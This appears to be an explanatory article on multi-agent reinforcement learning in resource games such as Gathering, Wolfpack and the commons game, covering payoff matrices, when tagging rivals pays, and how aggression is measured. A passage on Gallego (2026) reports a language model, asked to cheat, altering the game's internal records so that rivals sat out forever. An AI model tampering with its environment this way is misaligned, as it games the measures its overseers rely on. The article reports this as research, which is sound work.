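# Resource Competition and Aggression Among Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learners

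## What is a sequential social dilemma, and how do agents learn in one?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of programs, called agents, that learn by trial and error in a world they share with other learning agents. To study competition for resources, researchers put a few agents into a small simulated world, scatter food in it, and record what the agents learn to do when the food runs short. The agents often learn to knock each other out of play or keep others away from the food, even though attacking earns no reward. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), from the AI company DeepMind, set the pattern for these experiments, and later work has largely kept its vocabulary.

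### Agents, rewards and Markov games

At every time step, a reinforcement learning agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations. In Gathering, the food game that Leibo and colleagues built, the observation is a small colour image covering 15 grid squares ahead of the agent and 10 to either side. The agent has eight actions: stepping in four directions, turning left or right, standing still, and firing a beam. Collecting an apple gives a reward of 1, and an episode lasts 1,000 steps.

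Learning is meant to increase the agent's return, which is the total reward over an episode or, more often, a discounted sum $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ (between 0 and 1) shrinks later rewards. The default in Gathering was 0.99, so an apple 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of an apple now. At 0.9 it would count for almost nothing. Littman, in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994), also interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the game continues after each move, in which case 0.99 describes a game that lasts 100 moves on average.

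Littman's paper also brought Markov games into reinforcement learning. The usual model of a single learner, the Markov decision process, assumes that the environment responds to an action by fixed rules, so it cannot account for a second agent that is also learning. A Markov game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, and a separate reward function for each agent. Leibo and colleagues add an observation function because their agents see only part of the grid. A Markov game with one agent is a Markov decision process, and one with a single state is an ordinary payoff table. When there are several agents, each agent's return depends on everyone's policy, so an agent's best policy is defined only once the others' policies are fixed.

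### Learning beside other learners

The Gathering agents use Q-learning. Each agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the return it would get by taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing as well as it can from then on. After every step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\eta$ sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate was 2, the step brought an apple worth 1, and the best action in the new state has an estimate of 3. The new evidence is 1 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.97, and with $\eta$ at 0.1 the estimate moves from 2 to about 2.2. Repeated updates carry value backwards, one step at a time, from rewards to the actions that led to them.

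A grid world has far too many possible images to list an estimate for each in a table, so a neural network computes the estimates. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced this method, the deep Q-network, to play seven Atari video games from raw pixels. The agent takes some of its actions at random so that it keeps trying different ones. In Gathering, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 10% over training. The agent also stores its past steps in a replay memory and learns from random samples of them.

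Leibo and colleagues used independent learners. Each agent had its own small deep Q-network, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and treated the other agent as part of its environment. This approach is simple and takes little compute, but it breaks Q-learning's assumption that the environment's dynamics are fixed, because the other agent changes its policy as it learns. Garrido-Merchán (2026) states in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that an independent learner faces a Markov decision process only while the other agents' policies stay fixed.

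The replay memory makes this worse. Suppose an agent's memory is full of steps from a period when its rival rarely fired accurately. The agent keeps learning from those steps that the middle of the apple patch is safe, long after the rival has learned to aim. Foerster, Nardelli and colleagues (2017) describe this staleness in *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, and point out that learning isn't guaranteed to converge when the other agents keep changing. The Gathering experiments worked around the memory problem by discarding old data; by default, the memory held only the latest 100,000 steps.

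This often works anyway, but a policy that does well against the partner it trained with may do badly against anyone else. Littman's own experiment used a two-player soccer game on a 4 × 5 grid. A policy from two Q-learners that had trained against each other won 99.5% of its finished games against a random player and 76% against a hand-written one. Littman then froze that policy and trained a new challenger to beat it, and the policy won none of its 1,200 games against the challenger. Part of this failure is specific to the game, in which every predictable attack has a perfect defence, while plain Q-learning searches for predictable policies.

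Independent learners also don't consider how their own behaviour shapes what the others learn, which a cleverer player would exploit. *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (Shoham, Powers and Grenager, 2006) gives a small example. One player chooses between Up and Down, and Down gives it a higher reward in any single round, whatever the other player does. If the first player always chooses Down, the other learns to choose Left, and the first gets 2 a round. If the first player keeps choosing Up instead, the other learns to choose Right, and the first gets 3. An independent learner treats the other player as part of the environment, so it can't plan to influence what the other learns, though it might do so by chance.

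### The tagging beam

The beam in Gathering travels straight ahead of the agent. Two hits tag a player, which removes it from the game for a set number of steps. Neither player gains or loses reward from the tag. The commons game, in which agents harvest a stock that can run out, also has tagging.

If a hit earned reward, frequent firing would only show that agents do what they are rewarded for. Because a hit earns zero, the update rule above can give firing value only through the apples the agent eats later. Suppose an agent stands beside an apple, with a rival in its line of fire that has already been hit once. In this invented example, the agent's estimated return from the next step onwards is 20 if the rival stays and 23 if it is removed. Taking the apple is worth 1 + 0.99 × 20 = 20.8 and firing is worth 0 + 0.99 × 23 = 22.8, so the agent learns to fire. If apples were so plentiful that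 removing the rival raised the estimate only to 20.5, firing would be worth 20.3 and the agent would learn to take the apple. Firing always uses a step the agent could have spent eating, so it is worthwhile only when the rival would have taken enough apples to make up for that.

In this literature, aggression means the measured rate of beam use and does not imply intent. The rate never falls to zero during training, because an agent that picks one of eight actions at random a tenth of the time will fire on about 1.25% of its steps by chance. A rate well above that needs explaining.

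### The two-by-two social dilemma

Whether all this shooting leaves the agents worse off than peace would is a question about payoffs, and game theorists had a compact model for it long before anyone trained a neural network. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Both receive R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives T (temptation) and the cooperator S (sucker). Such a table is a social dilemma, in the formulation that Leibo and colleagues adopt, when four inequalities hold:

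1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R, which is called greed, or P > S, which is called fear, or both.

The third condition, the least obvious, requires that steady cooperation be better for both players than taking turns exploiting each other. With R = 3, T = 4 and S = 0, players who took turns would average 2 each, less than the 3 they get by cooperating. If T were 7, they would average 3.5, and steady cooperation would no longer be best for both.

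Greed and fear are differences between payoffs. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, spells out that the words refer to no feeling or thought, and the same goes for Q-learners. Greed is what a player gains by defecting on a cooperator, and fear is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector when it could have defected too. The three classic games differ in which of the two they contain. These are the payoffs that Leibo and colleagues use:

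| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) | Nash equilibria without random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | both defect |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | one defects, the other cooperates |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 | both cooperate, or both defect |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player gains by changing only its own. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player facing a defector gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so mutual defection is an equilibrium, even though each player would get 3 if both cooperated. In Chicken, a player facing a defector gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so mutual defection is not an equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt, each player does best by matching the other's choice, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

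Fatima, Jennings and Wooldridge recount in *Learning to Resolve Social Dilemmas* (2024) that an early definition of a social dilemma required defecting to be the better choice whatever the other player does. Of the three games, only the Prisoner's Dilemma meets that requirement. Most of the literature has since adopted a looser definition that, like the four inequalities above, also includes Chicken and the Stag Hunt.

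### From single moves to whole policies

In Gathering, an agent walks, turns, eats and sometimes fires over a thousand steps. No single action means "defect", so cooperation is a matter of degree. Defecting may also be hard, because hitting a moving rival takes skill. A payoff table doesn't show how long that skill takes to learn.

Leibo and colleagues therefore label policies as cooperative or defecting. They define a sequential social dilemma as a Markov game together with two non-overlapping sets of policies, one for each label. The researcher separates the sets by choosing a measurable behaviour and two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold are cooperative, those above the upper one are defecting, and those in between belong to neither set. In Gathering, the behaviour is beam use, counted only while both agents are in play. The payoffs R, P, S and T are the expected returns when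 policies from these sets play each other, and the game is a sequential social dilemma if the payoffs satisfy the inequalities from some starting state.

Researchers can't calculate such returns by hand, so they estimate them by having agents play the game. This method, called empirical game-theoretic analysis, produces an empirical payoff matrix. The following example applies it to an invented food game.

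First, train agents under various conditions and measure how often each resulting policy fires. Suppose five policies fire 1, 2, 6, 14 and 19 times per hundred steps. With thresholds at 3 and 10, the two mildest are cooperators, the two fiercest are defectors, and the one in the middle drops out. Next, freeze the policies, so that nobody is learning any more, and play them against each other. Three episodes of each pairing might give these returns, in apples:

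| Pairing | Episode 1 | Episode 2 | Episode 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator and cooperator | 41 and 39 | 38 and 42 | 40 and 40 | 40 each |
| Cooperator and defector | 12 and 55 | 9 and 59 | 15 and 54 | 12 and 56 |
| Defector and defector | 22 and 26 | 25 and 21 | 24 and 26 | 24 each |

The averages fill the matrix, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
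|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 40, 40 | 12, 56 |
| **Defect** | 56, 12 | 24, 24 |

These payoffs satisfy the inequalities, since R = 40 is greater than both P = 24 and S = 12, and 2R = 80 is greater than T + S = 68. Greed is 56 − 40 = 16 and fear is 24 − 12 = 12. Both are positive, so this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual defection is its only Nash equilibrium. If apples were abundant, the same rules might give R = 60, T = 58, S = 55 and P = 54. Greed and fear would then both be negative, and there would be no dilemma.

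For the Gathering game itself, Leibo and colleagues sorted policies by the world they had trained in, which was quicker than setting thresholds. Policies from worlds with plenty of apples and short removals counted as cooperators, and those from worlds with few apples and long removals counted as defectors. The researchers then sampled pairs of policies and had each pair play one episode, repeating this until the average in each cell stopped changing.

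An empirical game covers only some of the possible strategies, and its payoffs are noisy estimates, as Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald stress in their survey *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2024). Running more episodes reduces the noise. For a toy auction with three bidding strategies, they ran 10,000 simulations of each combination. Missing strategies are harder to deal with, and they can change the result. For example, the invented game could include a policy that leaves its rival alone until the rival fires, and then fires back. Two agents using this policy would collect about 40 apples each. If one switched to outright defection, the two would shoot at each other and the defector would collect only about 24. Peace is then also a Nash equilibrium, which the two-by-two matrix did not show. The thresholds don't classify this policy clearly either, because it uses the beam rarely beside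 a cooperator and often beside a defector. Whether the game counts as a Prisoner's Dilemma therefore depends on which policies are included in the table.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) extends the definition from two players to any number. Under this definition, a game is a social dilemma if the group does better when an agent cooperates, that agent may do better for itself by defecting, and everyone prefers universal cooperation to universal defection. The policies still come from learning algorithms.

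### The descriptive aim

Much of the earlier work on Markov games was prescriptive and asked what an agent ought to do. Littman's answer for the soccer game was to choose the policy with the best worst case. Leibo and colleagues instead ask "what social effects emerge when each agent uses a particular learning rule?" For that question, the independent learner's changing environment is not a defect, because people and animals also learn among others who are learning. Leibo and colleagues note that the family of methods that includes Q-learning is a leading candidate theory of how animals form habits, and they limit their model to the part of cooperation that comes from habit rather than deliberation.

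The payoff matrix summarises what would happen if players made a single choice between ready-made policies, which the agents never do. Shoham and colleagues warn against relying on equilibria to predict play in complex games. They give the example of rock-paper-scissors tournaments, where the only equilibrium is to throw at random, but the people who win do not play it. Similarly, if the matrix is a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting would give a player a higher payoff, but a given learner may not learn to defect.

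Some researchers would rather regulate emergent behavior than describe it. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) takes this view, and counts tagging in the commons game among the behaviors that can help an individual for a while but hurt the group later. In research that describes emergent behavior, though, the learning rule is part of the experiment. Each beam rate is measured for a particular kind of learner with a particular discount factor, memory and network size, and Leibo and colleagues varied all three settings along with the supply of apples.

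## When do agents in the Gathering game learn to attack each other?

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of agents in many versions of Gathering that differed only in two numbers. The apple respawn time is the number of steps before a collected apple comes back, so a longer respawn time makes food scarcer. The time-out is the number of steps a player spends out of the game after being hit twice. Tagging a player earned no reward in any version. Training ran for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes.

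Agents that trained with scarce apples and long time-outs fired their beams often, much more than agents that trained with plentiful apples and short time-outs. The differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When a firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

Leibo and colleagues call the length of the time-out "conflict-cost", which can mislead. A longer time-out hurts the agent that gets hit but benefits the agent that fires, which has the apples to itself for longer. Attacks became more common as the time-out increased, whereas a deterrent would have made them rarer.

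### When an attack pays

A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two settings work together. Suppose 0.4 apples appear per step and one agent can collect at most 0.5 per step. Two peaceful agents each get 0.2 per step. An attack takes 10 steps, during which the attacker eats nothing, and the time-out lasts 25 steps.

The attacker gives up 10 × 0.2 = 2 apples to attack. While the rival is away, the attacker collects 0.4 apples per step instead of 0.2, so it gains 25 × 0.2 = 5 apples. Without discounting, attacking yields a net gain of 3 apples.

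Discounting shrinks the gain from an attack more than the loss, because the loss comes first. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent loses 0.2 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁹), or about 1.9 apples, and gains 0.2 × (0.99¹⁰ + … + 0.99³⁴), or about 4.0. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses about 1.3 and gains only about 0.65, so attacking leaves it worse off. A longer time-out would not change this, because even removing the rival permanently would gain the agent only about 0.7 apples.

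If the supply rises to 1.2 apples per step, each agent collects its maximum of 0.5 per step even with the rival present. An agent then gains nothing by removing its rival, and it misses out on 5 apples during the 10 steps it spends attacking. The table adds two intermediate cases.

| Apples per step | Time-out | Discount factor | Gain from attack | Cost of attack | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
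| 0.4 | 25 | none | 5.0 | 2.0 | yes |
| 0.4 | 25 | 0.99 | 4.0 | 1.9 | yes |
| 0.4 | 25 | 0.9 | 0.65 | 1.3 | no |
| 0.4 | 5 | none | 1.0 | 2.0 | no |
| 0.8 | 25 | none | 2.5 | 4.0 | no |
| 1.2 | 25 | none | 0 | 5.0 | no |

In general, let $x$ be what an agent eats per step beside its rival, $y$ what it eats alone, $k$ the length of the attack and $N$ the length of the time-out. The attack pays when

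$$(y-x)\,\gamma^{k}\,(1-\gamma^{N}) \;>\; x\,(1-\gamma^{k})$$

With the attack and time-out lengths above and 0.4 apples per step, the break-even discount factor is about 0.945. Without discounting, the break-even supply is about 0.71 apples per step. Below 0.5 apples per step, one agent could eat everything, so $y$ is twice $x$ and the supply cancels out of the condition. Reducing the supply further would change the size of the gain or loss from attacking, but not whether attacking is worthwhile.

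The calculation assumes that every attack succeeds. If a failed attack takes the same 10 steps and gains nothing, an attacker with a discount factor of 0.99 has to succeed about 48% of the time to break even. Whether an attack is worth trying therefore depends on how well the agent aims and how well its rival dodges.

The example simplifies the food supply too. In Gathering, a new apple grows in a spot only after the last one there is eaten, so the supply depends on how fast the agents eat. The rival in the example also never shoots back.

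### Discount factor, memory and network size

Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents while keeping the game the same. Agents with a higher discount factor attacked more, as the calculation predicts. When apples were very abundant, even these agents did not learn to attack. This also fits the calculation, because apples came back faster than one agent could collect them.

A larger replay memory had the opposite effect. Agents that learned from their latest million steps attacked less than agents that learned from their latest 100,000. Leibo and colleagues argue that more experience of the rival improves an agent's dodging more than its aim. In the example, better dodging lowers the success rate of attacks towards the break-even point.

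That explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it. A larger memory also holds more outdated steps, which could raise or lower the beam rate. Steps from when the rival dodged badly would make attacking look better than it is, while steps from when the rival aimed badly would make ignoring the rival look safer than it is. Counting how many shots hit would have helped to tell these explanations apart.

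Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) note in *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary on DeepMind's website, that agents with larger networks attacked more at every level of scarcity they tried. Their explanation is that tagging a rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. An agent collecting apples needs to know where they are and can more or less ignore its rival, but to tag the rival it has to track a moving target, line up with it and hit it twice. A small network may never learn to do that well enough to benefit from it.

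Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) provide indirect support in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They trained pairs of independent learners in several runs that differed only in the random seed, then matched agents from different runs against each other. In a version of Gathering without tagging, agents from different runs collected 0.3% less than agents that had trained together. In Laser Tag, where tagging the other player earns a point, they scored between 34% and 72% less, depending on the map. Who the other agent is seems to matter much more for scoring with a beam than for collecting apples, where it hardly matters. However, the two games also had different maps and rewards, which may explain some of the gap.

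Given the network-size result, if a small-network agent leaves its rival alone, either attacking would not have increased its reward or the agent could not learn to attack. The beam rate is low in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Leibo and colleagues compared only two network sizes in each game, which is too few to establish how aggression changes as agents become more capable in general.

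### Why most of the dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas

Leibo and colleagues also estimated an empirical payoff matrix for each combination of respawn time and time-out. Some combinations were not social dilemmas. Most of the rest were Prisoner's Dilemmas, with both greed and fear as motives to defect.

The greed comes from the chance to remove the rival and eat all the apples. The fear arises because an agent facing an aggressive rival does better by fighting back than by staying peaceful. Leibo and colleagues observed that two aggressive agents typically take turns tagging each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful agent beside an aggressive one never does.

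The earlier example can be extended to show this, again with invented numbers and no discounting. Over 1,000 steps:

- Two peaceful agents collect 0.2 apples per step, or 200 each.
- An attacker facing a peaceful rival repeats a cycle of 10 steps of attacking and 25 steps alone. It eats 10 apples per cycle and collects about 286.
- The peaceful rival is in play for only 10 steps of each cycle. If it keeps eating at 0.2 per step during those, it collects about 57.
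- Two attackers who take turns each get one 25-step spell alone in every 70 steps, and collect about 143.

So the payoffs are R = 200, S = 57, T = 286 and P = 143. Greed and fear are both about 86, and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of the loss from mutual attack comes from the steps both agents spend fighting instead of eating.

Fear in this example depends on the attackers taking turns removing each other. If they could do so at the same moment, both would be out of the game for the same 25 steps and neither would eat. P would fall to 0, below the 57 that the peaceful victim gets, and the game would be Chicken. The type of dilemma therefore depends on a programming detail, whether the game allows simultaneous hits.

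### Wolfpack: the same matrix, the opposite effect

Leibo and colleagues built a second game, Wolfpack, in which two learning agents (the wolves) chase a third player (the prey). When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a set distance, the capture radius, receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The larger reward reflects the idea that two wolves can guard a carcass from scavengers better than one. The researchers measured cooperation, meaning hunting together, by the average number of wolves present at a capture.

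As in Gathering, the game's settings shaped what the agents learned. Wolves hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the capture radius was wider. Some wolves met up first and then hunted as a pair, while others found the prey alone and waited beside it for their partner.

The empirical payoff matrices for Wolfpack included all three classic dilemmas: Chicken, the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Some versions of Wolfpack and Gathering therefore have the same kind of matrix. In both games, agents with a higher discount factor defected more and agents with a larger memory defected less. But agents with larger networks defected more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack, a difference one would not expect from the matrices alone.

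Leibo and colleagues attribute this to which behaviour is harder to learn in each game. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy because the agent can ignore its partner, while hunting together requires each wolf to adjust to where the other is. In Gathering, an agent can ignore the other if it behaves peacefully. A bigger network helps with whichever behaviour requires more coordination, which is defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. The Gathering result is therefore weak evidence that more capable agents fight more in general.

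The payoff table can be a poor guide to what agents will learn, even when the game requires no difficult behavior. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a two-player Prisoner's Dilemma with single moves. With one method, agents learned to reward each other for cooperating, and they cooperated at a high rate under the original payoffs. When the researchers rescaled the payoffs, cooperation broke down, although greed and fear were both still present and the game was still a Prisoner's Dilemma.

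### What the beam rate measures

The evidence that scarcity leads to attacks rests on one measure, the beam rate. Leibo and colleagues calculated it by dividing the number of beam actions, including misses, by the number of steps on which both agents were in play. An agent that fires twice and hits twice in every 10 steps of shared play has a beam rate of 20%. With a 25-step time-out, its rival is gone for 25 of every 35 steps. An agent that fires on every other step and always misses has a beam rate of 50%, so by this measure it is far more aggressive, even though it never removes its rival.

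Some shots that miss still matter, because an agent can fire at the spot where an apple is about to reappear and make that spot dangerous to approach. Counting only hits would leave out this kind of guarding, so it would be better to report both shots and hits.

Dividing by shared playing time is sensible, since an agent has nobody to shoot at while its rival is away, but it works only if the count also excludes shots fired during the rival's absence. Leibo and colleagues do not say whether theirs does. An agent that fires only by chance, on 1.25% of its steps, would fire 12 or 13 times in a 1,000-step episode. If its rival were away for 700 of those steps and all the shots counted, its measured rate would be about 4.2%. Longer time-outs would then raise measured aggression even if no agent behaved differently. This could explain a small part of the time-out effect. It could explain the effect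 of scarcity at a fixed time-out only if the agents were already tagging each other more under scarcity.

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Leibo and colleagues, 2017) used an alternative score called peace, the average number of agents in play at each step. Missed shots do not affect the score, but the length of the time-out does. A single tag lowers it five times as much when the tagged agent is out for 25 steps as when it is out for 5. The score is therefore better for comparing agents under the same rules than for comparing different rules.

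The payoff matrices also have a weakness, because the cooperators and defectors trained in environments with different amounts of food. Their policies differ in how often they fire, but probably in other ways too. An agent trained where food was scarce may have learned to wait beside an empty patch, while one trained where it was plentiful may have learned to keep moving. When the two meet in an environment with a moderate food supply, either may do badly because the supply is unfamiliar rather than because of the shooting, and the payoffs combine both effects.

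Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, avoided this problem by training defectors and cooperators in the same environment with different rewards. In their two-player Gathering, apples came back after 40 steps and two hits removed a player for 20 steps. Defectors were rewarded only for their own apples, while cooperators were also rewarded for half of the other agent's. The researchers then blended the two policies in different proportions and played the blends against each other. The more an agent defected, the more it collected, whatever its opponent did, but the pair did best when both cooperated. This was again a Prisoner's Dilemma, now found with a different learning method (actor-critic learning, which adjusts a policy directly using a learned estimate of returns).

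Wang and colleagues also provide some support for using the beam rate as a measure. They trained a separate network to judge how cooperative an agent was from a sequence of game images, and they identify the frequency of beam use as the main cue in Gathering. The beam rate is crude, but it does distinguish agents trained only for their own reward from agents trained partly for their rival's, at least at the one respawn time and time-out they used.

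### Games that share the name

Later researchers rebuilt Gathering for their own purposes, and the name now covers games with quite different rules.

*Iterative Empirical Game Solving via Single Policy Best Response* (2021), which is mainly about a faster way of finding equilibria in empirical games, uses a version of Gathering in which apples grow back faster when more apples are left nearby. Agents that pick too many can therefore reduce the supply or end it, which never happens in the 2017 game. The beam is 5 squares wide and 20 long, and a player it tags sits out for 25 steps.

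The published code that this version was based on also let two agents remove each other in the same step, as in the change that turned the invented example from a Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken. Agents trained with this rule sometimes settled into removing each other repeatedly, so that neither collected anything, and the researchers changed the code to stop this. If they had kept the rule, their agents would have looked extremely aggressive for a reason that had little to do with the food supply.

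| Version | Agents | How apples return | Tagging | Learning method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leibo and colleagues | 2 | after a set time, varied between versions | two hits, time-out varied | deep Q-network |
| Lanctot and colleagues | 2 | at a fixed rate | none | deep reinforcement learning with a recurrent network |
| Wang and colleagues | 2 | after 40 steps | two hits, 20 steps out | actor-critic |
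| *Iterative Empirical Game Solving* | 2 or 3 | faster where more apples remain | 25 steps out | double Q-learning |

Only the first version systematically varied the food supply and the time-out. The replication by Wang and colleagues supports the finding that Gathering can be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it kept the respawn time fixed, so it does not test how the beam rate changes with scarcity.

### Policies written by language models

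Gallego (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, write the policy as a Python function instead of training a network. The function takes the full state of the game and an agent's number and returns an action. Ten agents, all running the same function, played Gathering on a map with about 120 apple sites, a 25-step respawn time and a 25-step time-out. The model then received the result and rewrote the function, and this cycle ran three times.

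Gallego compared two kinds of feedback. In one condition, the model received only its previous program and the average reward per agent. In the other, it also received scores for efficiency (apples the group collected per step), equality, sustainability (how late in the episode agents were still finding food) and peace, with a short definition of each. In both conditions, Gallego told the model to maximise the reward per agent.

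Gallego examined programs from both conditions. With reward-only feedback, a model wrote a program that gave each agent a vertical strip of the map and added rules for combat. An agent would shoot any rival that was one hit from removal, chase wounded rivals up to 8 squares away, fire the beam at anyone within 2 squares, and flee when it was one hit from removal. With the additional scores, a model wrote a program that assigned each square to the agent that could reach it soonest, sent every agent to the apples in its own territory, and never used the beam.

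The effect on the harvest was much smaller:

| Apples per step, all ten agents | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| First program, no feedback | 1.85 | 3.71 |
| Reward-only feedback | 3.47 | 4.58 |
| Reward and social scores | 3.53 | 4.59 |

With 120 apple sites and a 25-step respawn time, at most about 4.8 apples can appear per step, so Gemini's programs were near that maximum under either kind of feedback. Claude's runs with the additional scores ranged from 1.60 to 4.58, so the 0.06 difference between the averages is too small to mean anything. A hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple and never fires collected 1.29 per step, so most of the improvement evidently came from dividing up the map.

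The combat rules look more like a mistake about what would raise the score than a response to an incentive. The setup does not support reading them as a repeat of the Gathering result, in which a model told to maximise reward starts shooting. Every agent runs the same program, and the score is the average over all ten, so an apple that one agent takes from another adds nothing, and attacking can only waste steps. The waste may have been small because removing a few agents does not lower the average if the others can eat the apples they leave behind.

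The wording of the prompt may have contributed too. It described the beam as a way to remove "rivals" and included a helper function called "exploitative_action", although its sample program never fired. In the condition with additional scores, the prompt defined peace so that a higher score meant less aggression, which gave the model a hint about what to do as well as a measurement. Gallego's comparison changes all the scores at once, so it can't show whether the peace score removed the combat. The results also don't include how often agents fired in each condition, and the contrast between the programs is based on examples from representative runs.

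Gallego (2026), in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, states explicitly that using one program for all agents turns the dilemma into a joint scheduling problem, and that the resulting cooperation is not an equilibrium among self-interested players. In this follow-up, another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the prompts, feedback and helper functions that the program-writing model received, and kept the changes that raised the group's harvest. With four agents in Gathering, Gemini's programs collected 2.04 apples per step under the original setup, and Claude Sonnet's collected 0.03. After the rewriting, both models' programs collected about 2.5, shared almost equally among the agents. The successful changes dealt with which agent goes to which apples and when each apple will reappear.

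In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to look for ways to cheat. The model found that a policy could alter the game's internal records as well as read them. One of its attacks removed rivals permanently, without firing at them, by setting their time-out to infinity. The model cheated only when asked to, and Gallego saw no such cheating in the main experiments. A test closer to the 2017 experiment would give each agent its own program, written to maximise that agent's apples alone, and vary the respawn time. Gallego lists agents with different programs as future work.

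## How do agents come to exclude others from a resource that can run out?

Perolat and colleagues built the commons game for *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* to model fisheries, pastures, groundwater and other common-pool resources, where harvesting too fast leaves less to harvest later. Agents in this game can damage the food supply, unlike agents in Gathering, where a new apple always replaces an eaten one.

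The agents are independent deep Q-learners with the same rewards as in Gathering. The beam is 5 squares wide, and one hit, instead of two, removes an agent for 25 steps. Later researchers often call the game Harvest. Melting Pot, a suite of many-agent test worlds, includes a version named Commons Harvest.

### Why agents take the last apple

At each step, an empty apple square has a chance of refilling that depends on how many apples are within two squares of it. The average wait, in steps, is 1 divided by that chance.

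| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no regrowth |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Once an area is bare, nothing grows there until the next episode resets the map.

A hypothetical patch of five apple squares illustrates what behavior this rule rewards. The squares form a plus sign, so each is within two squares of all the others. An agent leaves a fixed number of apples uneaten and eats every new one that appears.

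| Apples left standing | Empty squares | New apples per step | New apples in 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.05 | 50 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.10 | 100 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.03 | 30 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.04 | 40 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that eats all five apples at once gets 5 for the whole episode, and one that always leaves three gets about 100.

Now suppose only one apple is left. An agent with the patch to itself can eat the apple for a reward of 1, or leave it and eat each new apple as it grows. With a discount factor of 0.99, leaving it is worth about 0.04 × 99, or 4 apples, so the agent should leave it. If twelve agents share the patch equally, the future apples are still worth 4 to the group but only a third of an apple to each agent. Whoever eats the last apple gains 1 and gives up a third, while the group loses a net 3. Perolat and colleagues cite this as the standard prediction of economic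 theory: people keep taking from a common-pool resource as long as the gain from one more unit exceeds their own share of the damage.

Holding back doesn't help an agent much either if its rivals keep eating. If there is a 5% chance on each step that a rival eats the last apple, leaving it is worth only about 0.6. Leaving the apple breaks even with eating it when that chance is about 3%.

Perolat and colleagues tested whether their agents could learn restraint by putting a single agent on a small map where moving at random sometimes uses up the resource. The agent learned to harvest sustainably, and its policy was close to the best possible. The learning method alone therefore can't easily explain overharvesting by a group of these agents.

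### Four measures of a group

When one agent learns alone, a rising return means that it is doing better. In a group, every agent can get better at finding apples while everyone's harvest shrinks. Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked four measures of the whole group:

- Efficiency is the number of apples the group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality. If everyone collects the same amount, it is 1.
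- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their apples. A group that eats at a steady pace through a 1,000-step episode scores about 500, and one that strips the map at a steady pace in the first 200 steps scores about 100.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play.

For $N$ agents with returns $R_1, \dots, R_N$, equality is

$$E = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2N \sum_i R_i}$$

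Two agents with 30 and 10 apples score 0.75. If one agent out of twelve takes everything, the group scores about 0.08.

Sustainability measures when agents eat and not how much, so a group that eats very little at a steady pace also scores about 500. The sustainability score needs to be read together with efficiency.

### Naivety, tragedy and maturity

On a large open map, the group went through three phases, which Perolat and colleagues call naivety, tragedy and maturity.

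The naive phase lasted until about episode 900. The agents started out moving at random and ate whatever apples they came across, which left plenty uneaten. The harvest was already close to its peak. The agents gradually learned to head for dense patches. They also learned to stop firing, because removing a rival gained them nothing while apples were abundant, so peace increased.

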